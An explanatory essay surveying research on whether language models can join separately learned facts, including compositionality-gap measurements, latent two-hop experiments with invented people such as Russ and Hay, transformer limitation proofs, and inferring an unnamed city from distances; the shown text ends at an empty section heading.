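# Can AI systems join unconnected facts and reason from incomplete information?

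## The claim and what would test it

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and it forms the core of AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since ChatGPT came out in 2022, people have argued about how much of what these systems do counts as reasoning. A common claim is that a language model can answer fluently, and often correctly, when somebody has already written the answer down, but can't combine facts nobody has put together for it or reach a sound conclusion when some of the evidence is missing.

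The strongest version of the claim is that a machine that learns by predicting text can only ever rearrange what the text contains, so a bigger network trained on more text would have the same limit. Many people hold a milder version, that present models are bad or unpredictable at joining unconnected facts and reasoning from incomplete information. One well-documented case of a model joining facts that nobody had joined would disprove the strong version. Testing the milder one requires measuring how often models succeed, and at which tasks.

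### How a model produces an answer

A neural network is a stack of layers. The bottom layer receives numbers, each layer transforms them and passes the result up, and the top layer produces the output. In a language model, the input is text that software has split into words or pieces of words (tokens), and the output is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), by Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives the example "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". After these words, the network should give "deserved" a high probability and "grapes" a very low one.

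During training, the network receives real text with the last word missing and guesses that word. A separate program then calculates how much to change each of the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make the true word more probable. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion weights. After training, the weights hold everything the model has learned, but nobody types facts into them and they contain no list of facts to look up. Developers then train the network further on conversations, computer code, and the choices of human workers who pick the best of several answers.

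How much a text predictor has to learn depends on what it has to predict, so a model trained only to predict text may do more than imitate. As a toy case, Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, sets out to teach a language model the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. The model's vocabulary has 17 symbols: fifteen tiles, the empty square, and a full stop for a solved board. Each sentence lists the 16 squares of a scrambled board and then the tile that moves at each step. The model only predicts the next symbol, but if its predictions are right for any scrambled board, it is solving puzzles.

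A trained model's weights stay fixed while someone uses it, but its context changes. The context is the model's input text: the question, any documents supplied with it, and whatever the model has written so far. A forward pass is one run of this text through all the model's layers, and it produces one token. That token is added to the context, and the next pass begins.

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can perform. To answer "Where was Russ's spouse born?" immediately, the network has to identify the spouse in its lower layers and then find the birthplace in the remaining layers, without writing the name. Researchers call this latent reasoning. If the model writes the spouse's name first, the name becomes part of the context, and later passes only have to find that person's birthplace. Written intermediate steps like this make up a chain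 of thought.

Users once had to request a chain of thought with a phrase such as "think step by step". Since OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, developers have trained their leading models to reason at length before answering, without being prompted. A failure in 2023 by a model that answered immediately is therefore weak evidence about what a 2026 model can do.

Some researchers think the change is cosmetic. In Live Science's *'Not how you build a digital mind'*, Federico Nanni of the Alan Turing Institute calls it "a trick", still next-token prediction "dressed up as a chain of thought". He is right about the mechanism, since the same kind of forward pass produces every token of the chain. But the written steps change the input to every later pass, so they can contribute to the answer.

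### Two arguments for a limit

The computer scientist Peter J. Denning makes the most sweeping version of the claim. In *Turing's Mistake*, Denning (2027) argues from tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot put into words. His publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, lists five domains of tacit knowledge: common sense, everyday dealings with other people and the environment, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and social and historical culture. Intuition and imagination are further examples.

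Denning argues that machines will lack human judgement because it depends throughout on tacit knowledge. A computer can only work on data and instructions that somebody or something has encoded in a physical form it can process. Tacit knowledge resists encoding because nobody can articulate it or even explain how the body holds it, so larger networks will not help. Denning's main example is Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to write down common sense as a database. After 40 years it held 25 million entries, which Denning considers still too few to make expert systems into experts.

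The second step needs checking. Cyc shows that people cannot write common sense down entry by entry. But a language model learns through billions of small corrections to its weights, and no person states the rule that the weights end up following. Denning accepts that neural networks will form their own machine tacit knowledge, which humans cannot read, so "nobody can articulate it" no longer implies "no machine can learn it". He can still reply that words are only symbols of meanings, and that a violinist's skill never gets into text at all. That may well be true of the violinist, but testing is needed to find out how much of a diagnostician's or a chemist's judgement leaves traces in text.

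The argument has also been used to predict what computers could not do. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, recalls that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus said computers could never drive cars, because driving relied on human skills that nobody could write out as instructions. The sociologist Harry Collins made a similar prediction from his own theory of tacit knowledge. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities, so nobody had to write out those skills, even if Dreyfus was right that nobody could.

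In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, Collins now accepts that computers can make real discoveries in closed domains, where people have already agreed on what the data are. He counts chess, mathematics and protein folding as closed. To illustrate the limit, he compares Kepler with BACON, a 1980s program that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. BACON found a pattern in data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to decide what to look for and what to treat as noise. Collins thinks only a member of a scientific community can make those decisions.

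Mitchell's account is a different kind of claim and is easier to test. She describes AI abilities as having no clear ceiling or pattern. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined the term for this, "jagged intelligence", in 2024. The Indian Express' *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* gives two examples. In the summer of 2025, AI systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A few months later, a software engineer in Sri Lanka told several chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive, and they advised him to walk.

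Mitchell points out that people who are good at one task are often good at similar ones, but that the same can't be assumed of models. She cites work by researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. Their size doesn't change the total of 190, yet all the models the researchers tested in 2025 did substantially worse on such variants than on the original problems. Mitchell suspects this is because models learn by passively predicting text, whereas humans act on the world and look for information.

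That explanation is a conjecture, but the unevenness itself is well supported. Because of it, we cannot infer from a gold-medal score that a model has common sense about cars, or from a blunder about cars that it cannot do research.

Other researchers hold views between Denning's and Mitchell's. In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) survey a large body of work, much of it from 2023 and 2024, in which models can handle each part of a task but fail to integrate the parts. They class this as a fundamental failure. Song nonetheless told Live Science that language models are "clearly part of the AGI picture" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI at human level in every area), though he doubts whether scaling alone will resolve every such failure.

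### Deduction, induction, abduction and intuition

"Reasoning" covers several things, and the dispute is partly about which of them models lack. Deduction draws out what the premises guarantee. If the bakery closes on Mondays and today is Monday, the bakery is closed. Induction goes from cases to a rule. A customer who has found the bakery shut on each of the last eight Mondays concludes that it closes on Mondays. Abduction goes from observations to a hypothesis that would explain them. If the bakery is dark on a Thursday and a plumber's van is parked outside, the customer might guess that a pipe has burst. That would explain both the dark window and the van, but the guess may be wrong, because the baker may be ill and the plumber may be visiting the flat upstairs.

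In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models are strong at induction and deduction but can't do abduction. His test case is Einstein's route to general relativity. 冷眸 (2026) translates the paper into Chinese and summarises it in *把爱因斯坦的知识喂给大模型，它能发明相对论吗？*.

A working definition of intuition is a fast judgement whose grounds the person does not spell out. For example, a mechanic listens to an engine for two seconds and names the worn bearing. The mechanic has made an abduction, quickly and without explaining it, so intuition is not a separate kind of inference. Intuition can be wrong, and human intuition deserves trust only under certain conditions. A model that answers at once, with no chain of thought, also gives a fast judgement without stated grounds, so under this definition machines are not incapable of intuition by nature. The open question is how good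 the model's judgement is.

### Four abilities under one claim

The claim bundles together at least four abilities:

1. Joining two known facts when asked. The question about Russ's spouse is of this type, and the work is deduction.
2. Inferring an unstated fact from scattered evidence. Nobody has told the neighbours about a new baby, but they have seen the deliveries of nappies, the lights at three in the morning and the grandparents' car.
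3. Noticing a connection nobody asked about. An accountant who is checking one client's invoices recognises a bank account number from another client's file.
4. Judging well when evidence is missing. A doctor has to choose a treatment before the test results come back, and ought to know how unsure to be.

Noticing a connection unprompted requires a far bigger search than joining facts on request. A question about Russ's spouse narrows the search to the two facts needed to answer it. Without a question, a reader who knows n facts has n(n−1)/2 possible pairs to consider. For a million facts, that is about 500 billion pairs, nearly all of them worthless, so most of the skill is in recognizing which pair is worth examining.

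Arguments about AI often confuse these abilities. Denning's argument, if sound, applies mainly to judgement with missing evidence, where experts rely on knowledge they cannot articulate. It has little bearing on two-step questions, in which both facts are already in words. Nor would answering every two-step question correctly show that a model would ever notice anything unprompted. Estimates of how dangerous AI systems might become also draw on the claim, and it matters a good deal which ability the writer means.

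### Four questions to put to any test

Mitchell thinks AI researchers should borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) introduces an interview in which she lays out six principles for doing so. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) summarises these principles, one of which is to distinguish performance from competence, because a subject can pass a test without the ability it was meant to measure, or have the ability and fail. Four questions help most in making this distinction when testing whether AI systems can join unconnected facts and reason from incomplete information.

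The task depends on whether the facts are in the context or in the model's weights. A model given two documents has to read and combine them, while a model that relies on its weights must first recall each fact. It can recall single facts correctly and still fail when it needs to join them. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) describes such a failure with a set of 100,000 individuals. The model could name a person's friend and could give that friend's birthday, but for individuals in a held-out group, it failed when asked for the birthday of the person's friend in a single question.

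Models can also fail when the facts they need are in the context. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026), a study of multi-step science questions, the retrieved text contained the correct item in nearly nine out of ten failures, but the models picked something else, answered vaguely or merged several items into one. That figure is a share of the wrong answers, so it doesn't measure how often models fail.

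When a report credits an AI with a discovery, it matters whether the model was asked for the connection. The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz built a calculation toolkit with Anthropic's Claude, and NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist* reports that it led to 36 manuscripts across 18 fields in three months. Anthropic's summary, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *If Claude Can Do The Technical Work, What Should Scientists Learn?*, says Claude "found connections" to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. But Schwartz had looked for problems that suited Claude, and experts steered the work. An ecologist told him that one result would probably "be met with a shrug". Schwartz, writing as a guest on Anthropic's site, concludes that scientists cannot trust Claude to judge what is interesting. The case is decent evidence that a model can apply a method from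 one field to another, but much weaker evidence that it can recognize what matters by itself.

Results also depend on whether the model could write out its reasoning. A test that forbids this measures what the model can do within a forward pass, which is worth knowing but is no longer how people use the leading models. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports failure rates of up to 18% on two-step questions whose separate steps the model had answered correctly. It then tests two aids, telling the model to think step by step and taking it through the sub-questions one at a time. Such comparisons help distinguish a model that lacks the facts from one that lacks room to combine them.

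Finally, the model may have memorised the answer, since training data include much of the internet and, with it, published test questions. Mitchell recounts in The Yale Review that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, but its scores fell sharply on later ones. She also describes a subtler case from 2018, in which a network classified skin lesions with high accuracy partly by using a shortcut: photographs of malignant lesions more often had a ruler in them. Testers can guard against both memorisation and shortcuts with questions written after training ended, invented facts that appear nowhere else, and rewordings that keep the logic the same. Exams designed for people lack these precautions because examiners could assume that no candidate had memorised thousands of books.

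## Two-hop questions: joining two facts the model already knows

To answer "Where was Russ's spouse born?", a model needs two facts: who Russ married and where that person was born. Researchers call this a two-hop question. The spouse is the bridge entity, the unnamed item that links the two facts.

A wrong answer to a two-hop question is weak evidence that a model can't join facts, because the model may never have learned one of them. Testers therefore also ask for each fact separately, and look at how the model answers the two-hop question when it knows both.

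### The compositionality gap

*Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press et al., 2022) named this failure the compositionality gap. It defined the gap as the proportion of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong among those for which it gets both single facts right.

Suppose a tester writes 200 two-hop questions. The model knows both facts for 120 of them and answers 78 of those 120 correctly. It fails on the other 42, so the gap is 42/120, or 35%. Dividing by all 200 would give 21%, but that number depends partly on how many facts the model knows. Suppose a bigger model knows both facts for 180 questions and answers 117 of those correctly. It scores 58.5% on the whole test, compared with 39% for the smaller model, but it fails on 63 of the 180, so its gap is also 35% and it is no better at joining the facts it knows.

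Press and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 family on questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, and the gap persisted up to the largest version, with 175 billion weights. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so this is history. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, repeated the measurement on newer models and on a wider range of tasks, such as finding a word's opposite and translating it into Spanish, or naming the birth year of a book's author. Their comparison across models uses four tasks with 100 examples each:

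| Model | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion weights | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion weights | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion weights | 74% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion weights | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3, no reasoning first | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasons first | 31% |
| GPT-4o, no reasoning first | 49% |
| o4-mini, reasons first | 18% |

Larger models do better, but the gains shrink as size increases, and Llama 3 did not improve at all between 70 billion and 405 billion weights. Reasoning before answering helped o4-mini, GPT-4o's successor in the table, a great deal and DeepSeek's model somewhat less. OpenAI does not publish how o4-mini works, so outsiders can't say exactly what produced its improvement.

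These averages depend heavily on the choice of tasks. For one small model, Llama 3 with 3 billion weights, the gap ranged from 20% on some tasks to 100% on others. Answers also counted as correct only if they matched the expected string exactly. All the models in the table came out in 2025 or earlier, so the percentages don't measure the leading models of late 2026.

### Hopping too late

A model that has to answer at once must find the spouse early enough to leave some layers for the birthplace. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for these steps inside six open models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families. For the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they found this sequence:

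1. In the lower layers, at the word "Imagine", the network forms an internal representation of John Lennon.
2. In the middle layers, information about Lennon moves to the last word of the prompt, "is".
3. In the upper layers, at that last word, the network looks up Lennon's spouse and arrives at Yoko Ono.

A representation here is the list of numbers that the network holds for a given word at a given layer. To find out what a list encodes, Biran and colleagues copied it into a different prompt that gets the model to name and describe whatever entity it is given. If the model then wrote about John Lennon, the numbers had encoded John Lennon. They could recover the bridge entity in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered correctly. In many of those cases, the model still answered the question wrong.

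Biran and colleagues suspected that the second hop sometimes fails after the first has worked because the bridge entity turns up too late, when the layers that hold the second fact have already run. In the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first showed up around layer 9 on average when the final answer was right and around layer 12 when it was wrong. That fits their explanation, but in three of the six models the difference was tiny or went the other way.

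Their better evidence comes from an intervention called back-patching. They took a representation from a higher layer, inserted it at a lower layer, and continued the forward pass from there, so that it went through some layers a second time. Between 32% and 66% of the failed questions were then answered correctly for at least one choice of layers. This count is generous, because one successful pair of layers was enough and nobody knows in advance which pair will work. Still, in those cases the network contained the second fact, and the ordinary forward pass had failed to retrieve it.

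Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, had earlier found the same imbalance with prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They found substantial evidence for the first hop, which grew with model size, but moderate evidence for the second, with no clear improvement in larger models.

A model can also answer a two-hop question correctly with no visible sign of the intermediate answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick could detect the English opposite inside the network before it produced the Spanish word. But when Llama 3 gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director. The model seemed to go straight from film to year. The route it took was only weakly related to its accuracy. So a correct answer doesn't by itself show that the model joined two facts, which matters for tests that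 use real people and films.

### What a proof can and cannot rule out

The experiments above show that models often fail. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) prove in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* that one part of the network must fail if the problem is large enough. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that uses an operation called attention to move information between words. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes a weighted average over the words in the context for every word.

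In their problem, the context contains n sentences of the form "The mother of John is Helen" and n of the form "Helen is a doctor". Then comes the question: what is the profession of John's mother? Mathematically, this is the composition f(g(x)), where g takes each person to their mother and f takes each mother to her profession. Suppose the layer has H heads, each head outputs d numbers, and the layer computes with a precision of p bits. The theorem states that the layer cannot solve the problem reliably if

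H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n.

The proof uses a scenario with three people. Faye knows everyone's profession, Grace knows everyone's mother, and Xavier has to name the profession of John's mother. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier a message but cannot talk to each other. Grace tells him that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know that he needs Helen's profession, so her message has to cover everybody. There are nⁿ possible ways to assign n professions to n people, and it takes n log₂ n bits to specify the correct one. If Faye sends fewer bits, at least two assignments must produce the same message, and Xavier cannot tell them apart. If he is asked about someone whose profession differs between those assignments, he can only guess.

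An attention layer has the same problem as Faye. Information from the sentences about professions reaches the question only through the heads' weighted averages. Each head contributes d numbers for its average and one more for the total weight, which makes H(d + 1)p bits across all heads. Peng and colleagues also show that if R is the shortfall, n log₂ n − H(d + 1)p, then the layer answers wrongly with a probability of at least R/(3n log₂ n), taken over all possible functions and questions.

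A layer with 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16-bit precision can pass on 96 × 129 × 16 = 198,144 bits. The theorem applies only when n log₂ n exceeds that figure, which happens above roughly 14,350 people. At 20,000 people, the guaranteed error rate is about 10%. At 1,000 people, n log₂ n is only about 10,000 bits, so the theorem does not apply.

This limit is real, but it applies to a single layer, and working models have dozens, so it is far from proof that language models can't answer the question about Russ. Peng and colleagues suspect that deeper networks share the weakness, but for composition they offer only anecdotal examples. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the method to several layers by treating each layer as one round of messages, and proves a hardness result for long sequences of compositions. That result suggests models will have trouble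 with long chains of facts, but two hops are a short chain for a network with a hundred layers.

The theorem also concerns facts written in the context, and its proof doesn't cover the different task of recalling facts from the weights. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a chain of thought plausibly avoids the obstacle for a single composition, but they prove that longer sequences of compositions would require the model to write far more text.

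### Russ, Hay and Showing

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) tests whether a model can join facts from its weights. The researchers invented the facts so that no web page could already have joined them. They made up 693 triplets, each with a person, the person's spouse and the spouse's birthplace. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing.

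They then trained existing models further on these facts, a procedure known as fine-tuning. For 450 of the triplets, the training data contained the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered once with a chain of thought and once without. The two-hop examples were meant to teach the model the type of task. For the other 243 triplets, they trained the model only on the single facts, in separate documents, and held back the two-hop questions for the test. Each question and answer came in 30 wordings, so that the model would learn the fact and not just one phrasing of it. In total there were 68,580 question-and-answer pairs.

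Balesni and colleagues ran this test on Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four recalled the single facts with accuracy at or near 100%. They also did well on two-hop questions they had never seen when allowed to write out the connecting fact first, as in "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing". When they had to give the city immediately, their accuracy was at chance level, close to zero.

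For the two open models, Balesni and colleagues could also check how much probability the model gave the correct city. On average, it was no higher than for a city taken from the answer to another question. The model could name Hay as Russ's spouse and could name Hay's birthplace, but when asked directly where Russ's spouse was born, it did no better than picking a random city.

#### Why the order of the layers is not enough

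The "hopping too late" account might seem to explain this. Earlier research suggests that a network stores a given fact mostly in a few neighbouring layers. If the fact about the marriage is in layer 20 and the fact about the birthplace is in layer 10, the forward pass has already gone through layer 10 by the time it retrieves Hay's name.

The order of the facts in the layers cannot be the whole explanation. If training scattered the facts evenly over the layers, the marriage would lie below the birthplace about half of the time, which is the order the model needs. A model with no other problem should therefore get about 50% of the questions right, or more, since it may hold some facts in several places, but the actual result was close to zero.

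Balesni and colleagues tested this by forcing Llama 3 to store the facts in the right order. They first trained it on the marriages, updating only layers 0 to 12, then on the birthplaces, updating only layers 12 to 24, and then on the two-hop questions, updating all layers. They went through the three stages twice. The model's predictions improved very slightly but stayed close to chance.

They also tried to make the model take the first hop by adding a training signal that rewarded it for representing the spouse at layer 10, at the point in the question where the description of the spouse ends. The model learned to do this for the people in the training questions but not for anyone else.

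They speculate that the model represents "Hay" in two different ways. When the model learns whom Russ married, "Hay" is an output, and the network learns to form whatever numbers lead it to print that word. When the model learns where Hay was born, "Hay" is an input, a word the network reads in the question. A two-hop question needs the output of the first fact to serve as the input of the second, but nothing in the training on single facts makes the two representations alike. That would explain why the forced order did not help. The upper layers held Hay's birthplace, but they had learned to supply it when the word "Hay" appeared in the question. A chain of thought avoids the problem because the model prints "Hay" and then reads it back.

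#### Two ways to make it work

Balesni and colleagues put the marriage and the birthplace next to each other in the same training document, and Llama 3 8B then scored above zero without a chain of thought. It also succeeded without fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts, mixed in with ten other triplets.

The same-document result is harder to interpret than it looks, because if "Russ" and "Showing" keep appearing in one document, the model can learn to associate them directly and never use Hay. Extra sentences about Russ and Hay's height and love of climbing did not lower accuracy. With facts about ten other couples in between, accuracy fell to chance, although the model still gave the correct city a higher probability than a random one.

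Models can fail even when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests newly trained models of up to 8 billion weights on a puzzle of seven short sentences: three birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question. Guessing would score 33.3%. The best models scored about 50%, but most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of background text were added to the puzzle.

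The clearest success came from joining an invented fact to a real one. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, has Scala as her favourite programming language. The model already knew from its original training that Martin Odersky created Scala. They asked, in effect, who created Nadia's favourite language. Across 17 small sets of such facts, the model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions without a chain of thought.

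Twenty percent is low. If nearly all the correct answers came from questions where the model knew the real fact, it joined the facts in about three cases out of ten, which would put the compositionality gap near 70%. But memory and direct association cannot explain the score, because Nadia doesn't exist and no document links her to Odersky. The model must have gone through Scala, which shows that latent two-hop reasoning is possible but unreliable.

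### The second fact needs practice

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a plausible explanation for why Scala works as a bridge when Hay doesn't. They trained a small eight-layer network from scratch on invented symbols, so they knew exactly what its training data contained. The network learned every individual fact, but only some of those facts also appeared in two-hop training questions.

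The network learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had served as a second hop in training. Late in training, it began to do this even when the first fact had only appeared alone. It failed when the second fact had only appeared alone, no matter how long it was trained.

Zhang and colleagues then examined the upper layers. When the network answered a question about a single fact, the lower layers found the answer, and the upper layers did little more than convert it into the right output symbol. A simple linear formula could reproduce almost everything the upper layers did. So these layers had never needed to look up anything about an entity that the lower layers had just found. When the researchers gave the upper layers extra training in such lookups, using only single facts, the network improved a lot on the questions it had been failing.

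This fits the results of Balesni and colleagues well. Hay's birthplace appeared only as the answer to a question that named Hay. Scala, by contrast, is famous, so a large model's training data probably contain many passages that refer to it indirectly and then say something about it, which gives the model practice in using it as a bridge. Nadia can be new because she only has to supply the first hop. Nobody has checked this in Llama's training data, so it remains a plausible reading.

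*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, by Karmim and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion using ordinary English sentences about 100,000 invented people. Each person had a simple biography, and some also appeared in combined statements, which gave a detail about someone's friend. The model failed on a held-out group of people whom no combined statement mentioned. Karmim and colleagues tried nine formats for the additional training text.

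For people who had appeared in combined statements, the model's accuracy on two-hop questions reached 0.76 in the best condition. For everyone else, it was 0.01 to 0.02 in all nine conditions. Text that named the friend each time left accuracy at 0.02 even for the people it described, but text that left the friend unnamed, as a two-hop question does, raised it to 0.54 in English and 0.71 in a compact database notation. Mixing named and unnamed versions in both notations produced the best result, 0.76. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 0.01 or 0.02 throughout.

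In some conditions the combined text crowded out the simple biographies, and the model's recall of single facts about the held-out people dropped as low as 37%, so some of the two-hop failures there happened because the model didn't know the facts. Missing facts don't explain the result in the best condition, where the model recalled 82% of the single facts about these people but answered only 1% of the two-hop questions.

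The other reason is that Karmim and colleagues used small models, with 124 million to 774 million weights, and did most of the work on the smallest. They argue that size doesn't matter, because no number of weights can make up for something missing from the training data. They may be right, but a large model is trained on far more varied text about each real person or place than these models were given about each invented person. They concede that they can't say whether ordinary text might supply the missing practice by itself. They also doubt that even the 0.76 reflects a general skill, and think the combined statements probably taught the model associations about particular people.

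If the trouble is that upper layers can't do what lower layers can, one remedy is to run the same layers twice. Zhang and colleagues report that a looped network, which feeds its output back in for a second pass, handles all their types of two-hop question. But in Zhang and Chen's *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026), which used invented data, an ordinary looped network answered almost no two-hop questions whose bridge entity had been absent from the two-hop training examples. Zhang and Chen got nearly perfect results from two variants of a new design, which passes the bridge entity to the second loop in the same form as an input word, when they trained on answers alone. When they trained the network to predict every token, as developers train real language models, accuracy rose and then fell again.

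*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) describes another training method, which lets a model answer two-hop questions about as well as it would with a chain of thought, and in less time. The failure seems to result from how developers currently build and train these networks, and it may not last.

### Questions that give away the answer

Most people want to know how models do with real facts, but these are harder to test cleanly than invented ones because a model can often get the right answer without joining the two facts. One example is the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984 and the Games were in Los Angeles, so the answer is the United States. But a model could also get this right because Johansson is American and her name appears near "United States" in many documents, or it could guess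 the United States because that is a common answer to questions about countries.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tried to remove such questions in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*. They started with about 100,000 two-hop questions and threw out every one whose subject and answer appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents. These documents stood in for the models' training data, which most companies keep secret. They put the remaining 7,232 questions to 41 models. They also asked each model the questions with the subject removed ("In the year the person was born, ..."). If the model still answered correctly, they didn't count its success on the full question, because it might have been a guess.

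On questions where they knew both facts, the two best models in the test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, answered 8.4% and 7.6% correctly without a chain of thought. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o answered 92.8% correctly.

Scores varied greatly with the type of bridge entity. When it was a country, as in "the national anthem of the country where this university is", Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.6% and GPT-4o 84.5%. When it was a year, as in "the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in this person's birth year", they scored 6.7% and 5.7%. The overall figure of 8% mostly reflects the year questions, because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions have a year as the bridge and only 166 have a country. If those proportions had been reversed, the same models would have scored about 80% overall.

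Yang and colleagues speculate that models do well with countries because their training text often combines facts about countries. That would fit the experiments on invented people, in which models needed practice with the bridge entity. By contrast, few writers have reason to mention who won the Nobel Prize in the year someone was born.

When Yang and colleagues built a comparison set with the same mixture of questions but no filtering, the models scored about three times as high, which suggests how much shortcuts had inflated earlier scores. They also went back to the celebrity questions of Press and colleagues and found that for 85% of them, the celebrity and the answer appeared together in at least one document of a single public collection. A joint appearance doesn't prove that a model used it, but some of GPT-3's correct answers may have come from association. If so, its true gap was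 wider than the published one.

Some real successes remain in the filtered test. For OLMo 7B, an open model, the researchers had all the training text in the order the model had read it. They found 110 questions where the model at some stage knew both facts and was unlikely to be guessing. It got 13 of these right at some point in training, and in 12 of those cases it learned the single facts before it began to answer the two-hop question. No training document contained the subject and the answer together.

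### Spurious successes and spurious failures

Having first seen their models fail completely, Balesni and colleagues warn about errors in both directions. Tests with real celebrities are prone to spurious successes, in which the model answers correctly without joining any facts, because it has memorised the combined fact or picked up an association. A spurious failure is a wrong answer caused by the artificial conditions of an experiment, and is more likely in tests with invented people. The same model would do better with facts it had learned in the usual way. Hay appeared in two single facts and at most one two-hop fact, while a real public figure appears in many contexts.

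The evidence suggests that a model can sometimes join two facts within a forward pass, and that it does so far more reliably for bridge entities it has often seen used that way. Models seem unable to join separately learned facts in the experiment with Russ and Hay, but seem to do it easily in the results for countries. The setup largely determined the result in both cases, so neither supports a general conclusion on its own, and a single percentage for "two-hop reasoning" means very little without the list of questions.

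All of this applies to models that must answer immediately. Most of the gap disappears when a model can write out its reasoning. GPT-4o went from 7.6% to 92.8% on the filtered questions, and there were almost no questions that it got right without written reasoning but wrong with it. Fine-tuned models that did very badly at naming the birthplace of Russ's spouse directly could work it out in one written sentence, although no document had connected Russ with Showing. This refutes the strong version of the claim, that a text predictor can only rearrange combinations somebody has already written down. But o4-mini still had an 18% gap on its four tasks, which is a reason not to call the problem solved, and the milder version of the claim still stands for models of that generation.

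The gap still matters when the model has no reason to write down the bridge entity. Suppose Russ asks an assistant to draft a speech he is giving in Showing. A human friend might remember that his wife comes from there and suggest a line about it. A direct question about Russ's spouse prompts the model to write her name, but a request for a speech may not. If the assistant doesn't write "Hay" in its reasoning, these experiments suggest that it is unlikely to recall her birthplace. This dependence on written steps also matters for oversight, since people can read what a model writes more easily than what happens between its layers.

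## The unnamed city: inferring a fact no document states

A two-hop question indicates which facts to join, because it mentions Russ and his spouse. Evidence for an unstated fact usually lacks such directions and is spread over many documents, none of which contains the answer. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can pool such evidence during training. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on short documents about a place called "City 50337". Each document gave the place's distance or compass direction from a known city, but none identified the place. The researchers then asked the model which city it was and what people eat there.

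The researchers call this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning. It is out-of-context because the model saw the evidence only in training, not in the prompt, and inductive because it has to combine many observations. They did not let the model use chain of thought.

### How distances identify a city

Suppose City 50337 is 6,000 km from Toronto. It could be anywhere on a circle of that radius around Toronto. Suppose it is also 7,000 km from Mumbai. The circles around Toronto and Mumbai cross at only two points, one in Paris and one in the Arctic Ocean north of Siberia. If the city is also 16,900 km from Sydney, it must be Paris, because the Arctic point is about 13,400 km from Sydney.

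Treutlein and colleagues made the task harder by adding a random error of up to 200 km to every distance and rounding the result. With errors that large, the three distances above would fit Brussels as well as Paris, so the model needs many more. The training data included 5,045 examples for each unknown place. Nearly all of them covered 500 known cities, giving a distance and a direction for each in five wordings. Every known city was at least 2,000 km from the unknown one, so the model could not identify it from a close neighbour. Each model had to learn five unknown places at once (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos), from 25,225 examples in total.

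The model could predict the distances by memorising all 500 of them, or by treating "City 50337" as a new name for Paris, since it already learned roughly where Paris is in its original training. Only the second method would help it answer a question about food.

### The general set-up and the baseline

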